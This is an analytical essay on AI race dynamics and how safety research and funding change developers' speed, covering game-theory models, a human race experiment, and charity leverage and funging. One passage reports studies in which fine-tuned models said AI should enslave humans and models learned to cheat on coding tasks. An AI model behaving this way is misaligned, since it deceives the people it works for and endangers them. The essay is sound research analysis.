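People often call a world hard either because AI is dangerous there or because safety research is slow, but in this model the two have opposite effects on speed. Greater danger gives firms more reason to slow down, because a disaster would end their own profits, while slower safety progress gives them less, because slowing down then means giving up more growth. Firms are least willing to slow down when safety progress is slow and they consider the danger too small to justify it.

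A danger also deters firms only if they recognize it. If the true hazard is 0.10 but both firms believe it is 0.03, they will race when g is 0.5, although they could sustain pacing if they knew the true hazard. In a hard world that looks easy, development may therefore be too fast as well as safety effort too low. Firms in this model care only about profit, so they would not slow down for a danger that threatened only other people. Firms that also cared about harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

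In the model, safety progress arrives at speed g whatever the firms do, and nobody can fund more of it. The model therefore does not estimate what outside researchers achieve, but changing its inputs shows how different kinds of safety work might affect the firms' speed.

- **Faster continuing progress.** Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 makes pacing possible at a hazard of 0.03, where only racing was possible before. Firms may then slow down because of the extra work (v is negative).
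- **A less deadly overshoot.** Suppose g is 0.5, the hazard is 0.06 and the firms are pacing safely. A new safeguard then cuts the hazard to 0.04. Pacing can no longer last, the firms race, and the risk rises from nothing to about 4% a year.
- **A single advance in the threshold.** Firms that are already pacing run up to the new threshold and then go on pacing. Their risk was zero and remains zero, so they spend the whole contribution on speed. Firms that are racing at full speed can't go any faster, so they offset none of it, and it reduces risk if the hazard grows with distance above the threshold.

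A single advance can do the most good for firms that are only slightly too far ahead to wait. In the example with a limit of 3.2 years, work that shortens the wait from 3.5 years to 3 leads both firms to pause. The risk of disaster during the pause is about 26%. If the firms instead raced forever at a constant hazard, disaster would eventually be certain, though this exaggerates the contrast because real races would not last forever. If the same advance came a few years later, the firms could still be too far ahead to stop.

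In the safeguard example, risk compensation more than cancels the safety gain. This result depends on the strong assumptions that the firms know the hazard has fallen and that they were already pacing before it fell. If they were racing at a hazard of 0.06 and kept racing at 0.04, the safeguard would make everyone safer. Work that limits damage is therefore most likely to backfire where fear of damage holds developers back.

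### Seeing whether a rival has slowed down

Pacing lasts only if each firm expects its rival to respond to a breach, and the rival can't respond until it sees the breach. AI companies often use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't observe the model. A firm can secretly build a lead during the lag, and it keeps that lead after the rival finds out and starts to race.

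With α at 0.3, β at 0.2, g at 0.5 and a 15% discount rate, pacing survives a lag of up to about one year at a hazard of 0.06 and nearly six years at a hazard of 0.10. Restraint is also easier to sustain under secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, because cheating puts the cheater at greater risk. When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, shortening the lag doesn't help, because the firms would race even if they could see everything.

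An outside evaluator working inside a company could shorten the lag by reporting internal progress. This work can lower v by making restraint easier to sustain, even though it adds nothing to safety research and may not find any flaws in a model.

However, more transparency is not always better. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that can only stop permanently. In its model, the risk comes from advancing the technology, not from using it, so a firm that stops keeps earning from what it has already built. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops, because a firm that stopped would fall behind and still be in danger from its rival's continued development.

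The firms may also distrust each other. In one example, each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it to race whatever happens. The technology is very dangerous, with a hazard of 1 a year, so even a small chance that the rival will stop is worth something. How quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped then matters in an unexpected way:

- With an average delay of three years, rational firms may all stop immediately or may race forever.
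- With a delay of one year, they race in every equilibrium.
- With a delay of about half a year or less, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

When firms learn of each other's decisions moderately quickly, each loses little by continuing until its rival has proved that it has stopped. If both wait for that proof, neither stops. Very fast news solves this problem because the firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow almost at once. A moderately fast monitoring scheme could therefore do harm among firms that distrust each other, although this depends on firms being unable to restart after they stop.

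In both models, greater danger makes restraint more likely. In *Racing to Ruin*, when firms can see each other, a higher hazard brings forward both the earliest and the latest points at which they might stop. But that model doesn't include safety progress, so it can't show whether outside research would make firms more likely to stop or to continue.

### How strong the incentive to race might be

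A November 2026 paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race between three laboratories during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each laboratory chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers.

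In the baseline, racing laboratories use half of their computing power for capabilities, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%.

The paper measures the incentive to race by how much safer an extra month would have to make the world before a laboratory accepted the delay. Under the common rule, a month is worth taking if it lowers the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory requires 8.3 points, about 33 times as much. The 8.3 points have three parts:

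- 0.25 points come from preferring profits sooner.
- 0.5 points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates.
- 7.5 points come from the chance of taking a commercial prize from the others.

The 7.5 is calculated from assumptions, not measured. The paper assumes that laboratories spend half of their computing power on capabilities, then works out how valuable a lead would have to be to explain that share. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a forecasting group's scenario. If the chance is 25% instead, racing laboratories require only 1.7 points for a month's delay. The size of the incentive is therefore very uncertain, but it is larger than the common rule's in both cases.

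The paper also varies how productive safety research is, which gives the closest available estimate of risk compensation in AI.

| Productivity of safety research | Computing power spent on capabilities | Risk if that share stays at 50% | Risk after laboratories respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 of baseline | 95% | 86% | 89% |
| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 61% | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 51% | 59% |
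| Twice | 95% | 32% | 44% |

When safety research becomes more productive, the laboratories speed up, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. The example based on Jensen and colleagues' equations gives a similar figure of about 30%, but the agreement is partly luck because both figures depend on assumed values. For a contributor, this speedup has about the same effect on risk as a crowding coefficient of −0.3. The work is still well worth doing, but it reduces risk less than it would if speed were fixed.

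This seems to contradict *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where faster safety progress favours restraint. The results differ because of what laboratories can do and how safety works. Here, laboratories must keep to a constant share of computing power, so they can't agree to slow down on condition that the others do, and there is no pacing equilibrium for safety progress to support. There is also no level of capability below which AI is safe. Safety knowledge reduces the danger at every level, so once it has removed most of the danger, another month's delay reduces it only slightly further.

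The models' results do agree when safety research progresses slowly. When it is only three quarters as productive as in the baseline, the laboratories also race at the maximum speed, because a month's delay improves safety too little to be worthwhile. In this paper, the laboratories show the most restraint when safety research is productive enough to make waiting useful but not so productive that waiting seems unnecessary.

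When one laboratory holds back, its rivals hold back too, but not by much. If one of three laboratories cuts its capabilities research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three made the same cut, the risk would fall to 6%. After a small cut, however, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving laboratory keeps and speed up if it is small, so a company that hopes to lead by example would need to know which applies.

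### How people behave in a small-scale race

All of these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a simple version of the problem. The 338 people whose choices it analyses were recruited online and played in pairs as companies developing a technology.

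In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players shared the prize. A winning or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

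Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a comparison of the 60% and 90% versions. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the risk was higher, but found no significant difference. They also expected risk-averse people to choose Unsafe less often, but found no significant evidence of this.

One reason may be that each choice added little risk. In a typical race of nine rounds, one Unsafe choice raised the chance of a setback by 10 percentage points in the 90% version and by about 7 in the 60% version. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, one Unsafe choice was enough to win. The researchers later added the 10% version to see whether a much lower risk would produce a clearer contrast. Typical behaviour in that version differed more from behaviour in the other two, but the difference was not statistically significant in their analysis of choices after the first round.

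The finding in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis, which the researchers did after seeing their registered predictions fail. It needs a new experiment to confirm it, because people who look for many patterns will find some by chance. The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents' unsafe choices. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

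The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, a barely statistically significant effect (p = 0.048). When the analysis left out players' first-round choices, the effect was slightly smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.113). But among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more inclined to choose Unsafe again.

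Players who fell behind behaved much like the follower in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, who races to catch up. But the experiment doesn't test that model's prediction that greater danger encourages restraint, because a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. If the danger were shared, people might hold back more because their own restraint could save them, or less because a reckless opponent could ruin them anyway.

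## How one contributor can bring in others

In the race experiment, players copied each other's unsafe choices. Safety work can spread too, for example when one foundation's grant reassures another foundation, or when a surprising result gives other researchers something to investigate. The crowding coefficient, c, is then above zero. But the money and people that a safety project attracts have often come from another one, so a contributor who wants to count them has to consider where they would have gone otherwise.

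### Leverage and funging

GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, quantifies these effects when it compares global health programmes. In its terminology, *leverage* means influencing how others spend their money, and *funging* (from "fungibility") means replacing money that others would have given.

GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives the example of a charity that spends $5,000 on pills, which causes the government to spend another $5,000 handing them out. Together they save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money. GiveWell used to divide the full $10,000 by 1,000 lives, which gives $10 per life. It now credits the charity with all the lives saved except the 250 the government would have saved anyway, and divides the charity's $5,000 by the remaining 750, which gives about $6.67 per life.

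The same method works for safety effort. Suppose a grant of 100 leads other funders to withdraw 40 and attracts 20 from elsewhere. The project gains 100 − 40 + 20 = 80, so c is −0.2. The grant's overall effect depends on where the 40 goes and where the 20 came from.

| | Attracted 20 is new to safety | Attracted 20 comes from equally useful safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn 40 leaves safety | 80 | 60 |
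| Withdrawn 40 goes to safety work half as useful | 100 | 80 |

The result could fall below 60 if the withdrawn 40 belongs to a developer that spends it on making models more capable.

GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) uses the example of a programme that gives children preventive malaria medicine. GiveWell thinks there is a 20% chance that one of two large malaria funders would pay for it in Sokoto State, Nigeria, if GiveWell didn't, and a 65% chance in Togo. It considers the Global Fund's alternative spending about 14% as valuable. Using that figure for both funders, a dollar keeps about 83% of its value in Sokoto (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.14) but only 44% in Togo. This is one important reason GiveWell rates the programme in Sokoto about 30 times as cost-effective as giving people cash, and the programme in Togo only 11 times.

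A reader asked whether the 20% and 65% estimates were arbitrary. A GiveWell employee replied that such estimates are necessarily subjective, but that GiveWell has occasionally checked whether others funded programmes it had turned down. AI safety funders could do the same with rejected applications, which would be one of the few direct ways to measure displacement. This would probably underestimate displacement for accepted proposals, because they are better and so more likely to attract other funders.

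Displacement can also happen inside a single funder's budget. GiveWell (2021) warns that a donor who gives $50 to GiveWell's favourite vitamin programme may free $50 of GiveWell's money for malaria nets. A few large foundations provide much of the charitable money for AI safety. If one of them would have topped up a group's funding, a small donor who supports that group is in effect paying for the foundation's next-best grant.

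If a charity shows that a new programme works and a government takes it over years later, GiveWell weighs that by judgement and leaves it out of its calculations. This kind of leverage matters a great deal for AI safety, because most of the ways safety work might attract more safety work are similarly slow and hard to predict.

### The first funder

Some projects can do little until they reach a certain size. If a laboratory needs $3 million of computing equipment, nobody wants to be the only donor to give it $300,000, but a large first grant brings the target within reach. A first grant may also persuade others that somebody has examined the project closely and thinks it is good.

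List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested the effect of early money in a real appeal to buy computers for a new environmental policy centre at the University of Central Florida. They wrote to 3,000 well-off households that had given to charity before, split them into six groups of 500, and asked each group to help buy a separate $3,000 computer. They told each group that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the cost. At each level, they also promised one of the two groups a refund if it missed its target.

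| Share of cost already raised | 10% | 33% | 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed money | $300 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Households that gave | 3.7% | 6.4% | 8.2% |
| Average gift | $15.42 | $26.12 | $39.87 |
| Average total per group | $291 | $834 | $1,630 |

Raising the seed money from $300 to $2,000 brought in about $1,340 more in gifts per group, or 79 cents for each extra dollar, so c was about 0.8. That is a strong response, but the extra gifts would not have covered the extra seed money if the fundraisers had supplied it themselves.

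The need to reach a minimum size does not explain the results well. On that theory, gifts should jump once the seed money is large enough, and a refund should make seed money unnecessary because donors risk nothing. Instead, gifts rose gradually, and seed money worked about as well with a refund as without one. List and Lucking-Reiley thought a more promising explanation was that seed money signals quality. *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People’s Donations* also mentions quality signals, and adds that people tend to imitate prominent donors.

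Small donors who have just heard of a cause have to rely on such signals. A foundation with its own experts can judge a project for itself, and might take a rival's large grant as a sign that the project no longer needs money. List and Lucking-Reiley expected gifts to fall if the seed money came close to the full cost. They didn't measure whether people gave less to other charities that year, so some of the 79 cents may have come from those charities.

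Early funding for AI safety work should attract the most additional money where other funders already think the problem is serious but can't tell which projects are good. It should attract little where alignment looks easy, because few funders are looking for projects.

### A government fund that grew

The UK's Alignment Project, which funds independent alignment research, is the clearest recent case of co-funding in AI safety. It was a £15 million fund in 2025, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. Anthropic backed it at its launch in July 2025, according to UKTN's *OpenAI and Microsoft pledge millions to fund UK’s AI Security Institute* (2026). By February 2026 the total had passed £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of this, and the first grants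 went to 60 projects in eight countries.

If the original £15 million attracted the whole increase of £12 million, c would be 0.8, the same as in the Florida experiment. But this is close to an upper limit, since some of the later funders might have supported similar research anyway. It also doesn't measure what the government's own money attracted, because the original fund already included money from others.

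Some of the later money was more likely to be new than the rest. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* presents the company's grant as support for ideas that people can pursue outside the leading laboratories, and an OpenAI vice-president told the government that the grant "complements" the company's internal work. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI said it would not influence which projects were chosen, only increase how many the fund could support. If so, the grant was new money for independent researchers, unless OpenAI would otherwise have given it to different ones. By contrast, backers such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund exist to pay for AI safety, so their contributions probably came at the expense of other safety grants.

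The growth may not last. In February the government promised a second round of grants for the summer. By August, the AI Security Institute had said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Training people and giving them problems

New researchers need a problem they can start on, someone to supervise them and a job afterwards. Work that supplies any of these can keep attracting people for years, which is why c reached 9 in Cotton-Barratt's growth model.

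Suppose an experienced researcher spends a year supervising ten students, and six of them go on to work in AI safety. If four of the six would have done so anyway, the supervision has added two people to the field. If employers have more good applicants than posts, it may have added nobody, because the graduates take jobs that others would have filled. Training therefore brings in the most additional effort where money is plentiful and skilled people are scarce. It also takes time, so it should add more if dangerous AI is ten years away than if it is two years away.

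Public research money can have similar effects on companies. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, studied research spending in 26 industries across 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, and in about 12,500 French firms from 1980 to 2015. Governments may help industries that are already thriving or in trouble, so comparing public and private spending alone would be misleading. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in each country's total defence research budget, which depends largely on wars, terrorist attacks and politics. For the comparison between countries, they used the way the United States and France divided their defence research money to predict how much each industry would receive.

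In the 2020 revision of the paper, an industry that received 10% more public research money spent about 5% more on its own research the following year. At average values, companies added $6 for every public dollar, because companies in most industries spend far more on research than governments give them, and even a small percentage increase is a lot of money. In American aerospace, where public money was a much larger share, the same estimate implies about 64 cents of private research per dollar of defence research. French firms added about €0.85 per euro, though that estimate was just short of statistical significance at the 5% level.

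Companies may respond this way because laboratories and equipment bought for a public project are useful for other projects, and scientists carry what they learn from one project to the next. Discoveries can also help other firms in the same industry. The opposite could happen if specialists were so scarce that public projects took them from private ones. Simple correlations suggest that companies hired more researchers rather than just paying existing ones more, but the estimates designed to isolate cause and effect were mostly too imprecise to confirm this.

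The study is limited as evidence about AI safety in two ways. First, the public money went to companies, whereas many AI safety grants go to universities and nonprofits. Moretti and colleagues found no significant effect on company research when governments funded universities and other non-business institutions. Second, the increase was in private research of every kind, not defence research in particular. An AI developer given public money for safety might likewise expand its research in general, including research that makes models more capable. The study is therefore evidence that public research money doesn't always displace private money, but it doesn't show that safety grants attract safety work.

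Newcomers may also choose the wrong problems. A training programme adds less per graduate if it sends people to a crowded topic such as interpretability. Some graduates may leave for capabilities research, where they could do harm.

### Demonstrations of a hidden problem

In the earlier table of easy and hard problems, effort rose by 80 units when people were shown that an easy-looking problem was hard. A demonstration should therefore attract the most effort in a hard world that looks easy. In a world that really is easy, an honest demonstration would reveal little, and a contrived one could take effort from better uses.

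For example, in February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model to write insecure code without warning the user also made it misbehave on unrelated subjects, including by saying that AI should enslave humans. In June, OpenAI published its own experiments, which linked the effect to patterns of activity inside its models and showed that a little more training could reverse it. In November, Anthropic reported similar behaviour in models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks.

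The later papers build openly on the first one, so it clearly drew other researchers to the topic. It is less clear that total safety effort rose, because most of the people who followed up the result already worked on safety and would probably have studied another safety problem otherwise. The work may still have become more useful, because OpenAI could examine the internals of its own models and the original team could not.

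Demonstrations don't suit every problem. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* lists dozens of essays and comments in which Wei Dai has tried to make obscure AI risks clear to himself and others. These include the risks that AI will corrupt people by giving them power and that it will manipulate them, deliberately or not. Many of the problems are philosophical, so no experiment would alarm a government minister about them. Dai wants AI researchers, funders, company leaders, policymakers, their advisers and the public to understand these problems, but doubts that even the greatest plausible effort could achieve this for all of them.

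He suggests that it might do more good to persuade decision-makers instead that important problems probably exist that neither they nor their advisers can see. They would then have a reason for caution even after solving every problem they knew about. This is harder for them than reacting to an experiment, because they have no specific fault to fix and no obvious point at which to stop worrying.

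### Methods cheap enough to adopt

A developer may care about a safety problem but consider the available solution too expensive. Suppose a safeguard is worth 10 units to the developer but costs 15 to implement, so the developer does nothing. Outside researchers then spend 4 units reducing the cost to 8. The developer adopts the safeguard and spends 8 units of its own, so c is +2. If the researchers spend another 4 units reducing the cost to 5, the developer spends 3 units less, and c for this second investment is −0.75. Making a method cheaper attracts effort only until developers find it worth adopting. After that, it mainly saves them money, although it may lead slower rivals to adopt the method too.

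When developers adopt a safety researcher's method, it can also be hard to tell how much safety work the researcher has brought in. In the best-known case, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by safety, published a way to train AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour in 2017. Developers later put large teams and a great deal of computing power into this kind of training because it turned language models into useful chatbots such as ChatGPT. It made models more obedient and less offensive, but also much easier to sell. Some of this effort was safety work and some was product development, and nobody can separate the two cleanly. Developers might also have invented something similar themselves within a few years.

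This route should work best if alignment is moderately hard. If it is easy, developers will probably find cheap methods without help. If it is very hard, no cheap method will be enough, and widespread use of an inadequate one could make people complacent.

### Policies written before a crisis

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments change policy when public concern about a problem, a workable proposal and political willingness come together. A serious failure can create the concern, but someone still has to write the proposal. After a failure, officials want to act quickly and often turn to proposals that have already been written.

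Someone who drafts a plan in advance spends a little effort now in the hope of influencing a much larger effort later. In the earlier warning-shot calculation, a well-aimed response lowered the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Preparation that raised the chance of such a response from 20% to 25% would lower the risk by an average of half a percentage point if the failure happened, and would have no benefit if it didn't. It could also make a badly aimed response less likely. Advance work is therefore most valuable in worlds where survivable failures are likely and officials already know and trust the people offering the plan.

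Advocacy can also attract opposition. Suppose opponents would pay up to 100 to stop a law, and the law's chance of passing equals its supporters' share of all lobbying money (a Tullock contest). If supporters spend x, the opponents do best by spending 10√x − x, which gives the law a √x/10 chance of passing.

| Supporters spend | Opponents spend | Chance that the law passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
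| 4 | 16 | 20% |
| 16 | 24 | 40% |
| 36 | 24 | 60% |

When supporters increase their spending from 1 to 4, opponents increase theirs from 9 to 16. The chance of success still doubles, though it would have risen to 31% if opponents had kept spending 9. Once supporters spend more than 25, any further increase makes opponents spend less, because trying to keep up is no longer worth it to them. Opposition in this model reduces the value of advocacy but doesn't eliminate it. A real campaign could have a worse result, for instance if it turned a technical question into a party dispute.

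Election spending in 2025 and 2026 doesn't establish how strong this effect is. Leading the Future, which opposes AI regulation, had its $100 million before safety groups became major spenders, so its money may have prompted some of their spending. It received no new donations once they were prominent, but that is only weak evidence that its donors don't immediately match what safety groups spend.

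### Several claims to the same response

Suppose a charity's demonstration, a journalist's article and a lawyer's draft rule were all necessary to persuade a government to spend 90 on safety. Each contributor can truthfully claim that the 90 would not have come without them, so their claims add up to 270. A contributor deciding whether to take part should count the full 90 if the other two are certain to contribute. A foundation that paid for all three would have brought in 90 in total, and should compare that with their combined cost.

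If any one of the three would have been enough, it is possible to make the opposite mistake and give none of them credit, because none made a difference given the other two. Together they still caused the whole 90. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each contributor adds over every possible order of joining, gives each of them 30 in both cases. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but the next contributor can't use it to work out whether joining will change anything.

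Credit for attracting other people's money is hardest to assign when the sum is large. GiveWell's method of counting leverage made one deworming charity look twice as cost-effective as it would if everyone's costs counted equally, partly because drug companies donated the pills. In *How should others’ donations be accounted for in cost*, someone questioned this because the manufacturer GSK seemed to be responding to the World Health Organization and others, not to the charity's donors.

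GiveWell (2011) warned that the more leverage a donor claims, the more likely someone else is leveraging the donor. A company that puts in ten dollars for every dollar from a charity may have planned to fund the whole project and welcomed a small contribution. GiveWell guessed that a donor has more real influence when the other party puts in well under a dollar for each dollar the donor gives. The Alignment Project has more than a dozen backers besides the AI Security Institute. If each claimed credit for attracting all the others' money, their claims would add up to many times the £27 million in the fund.
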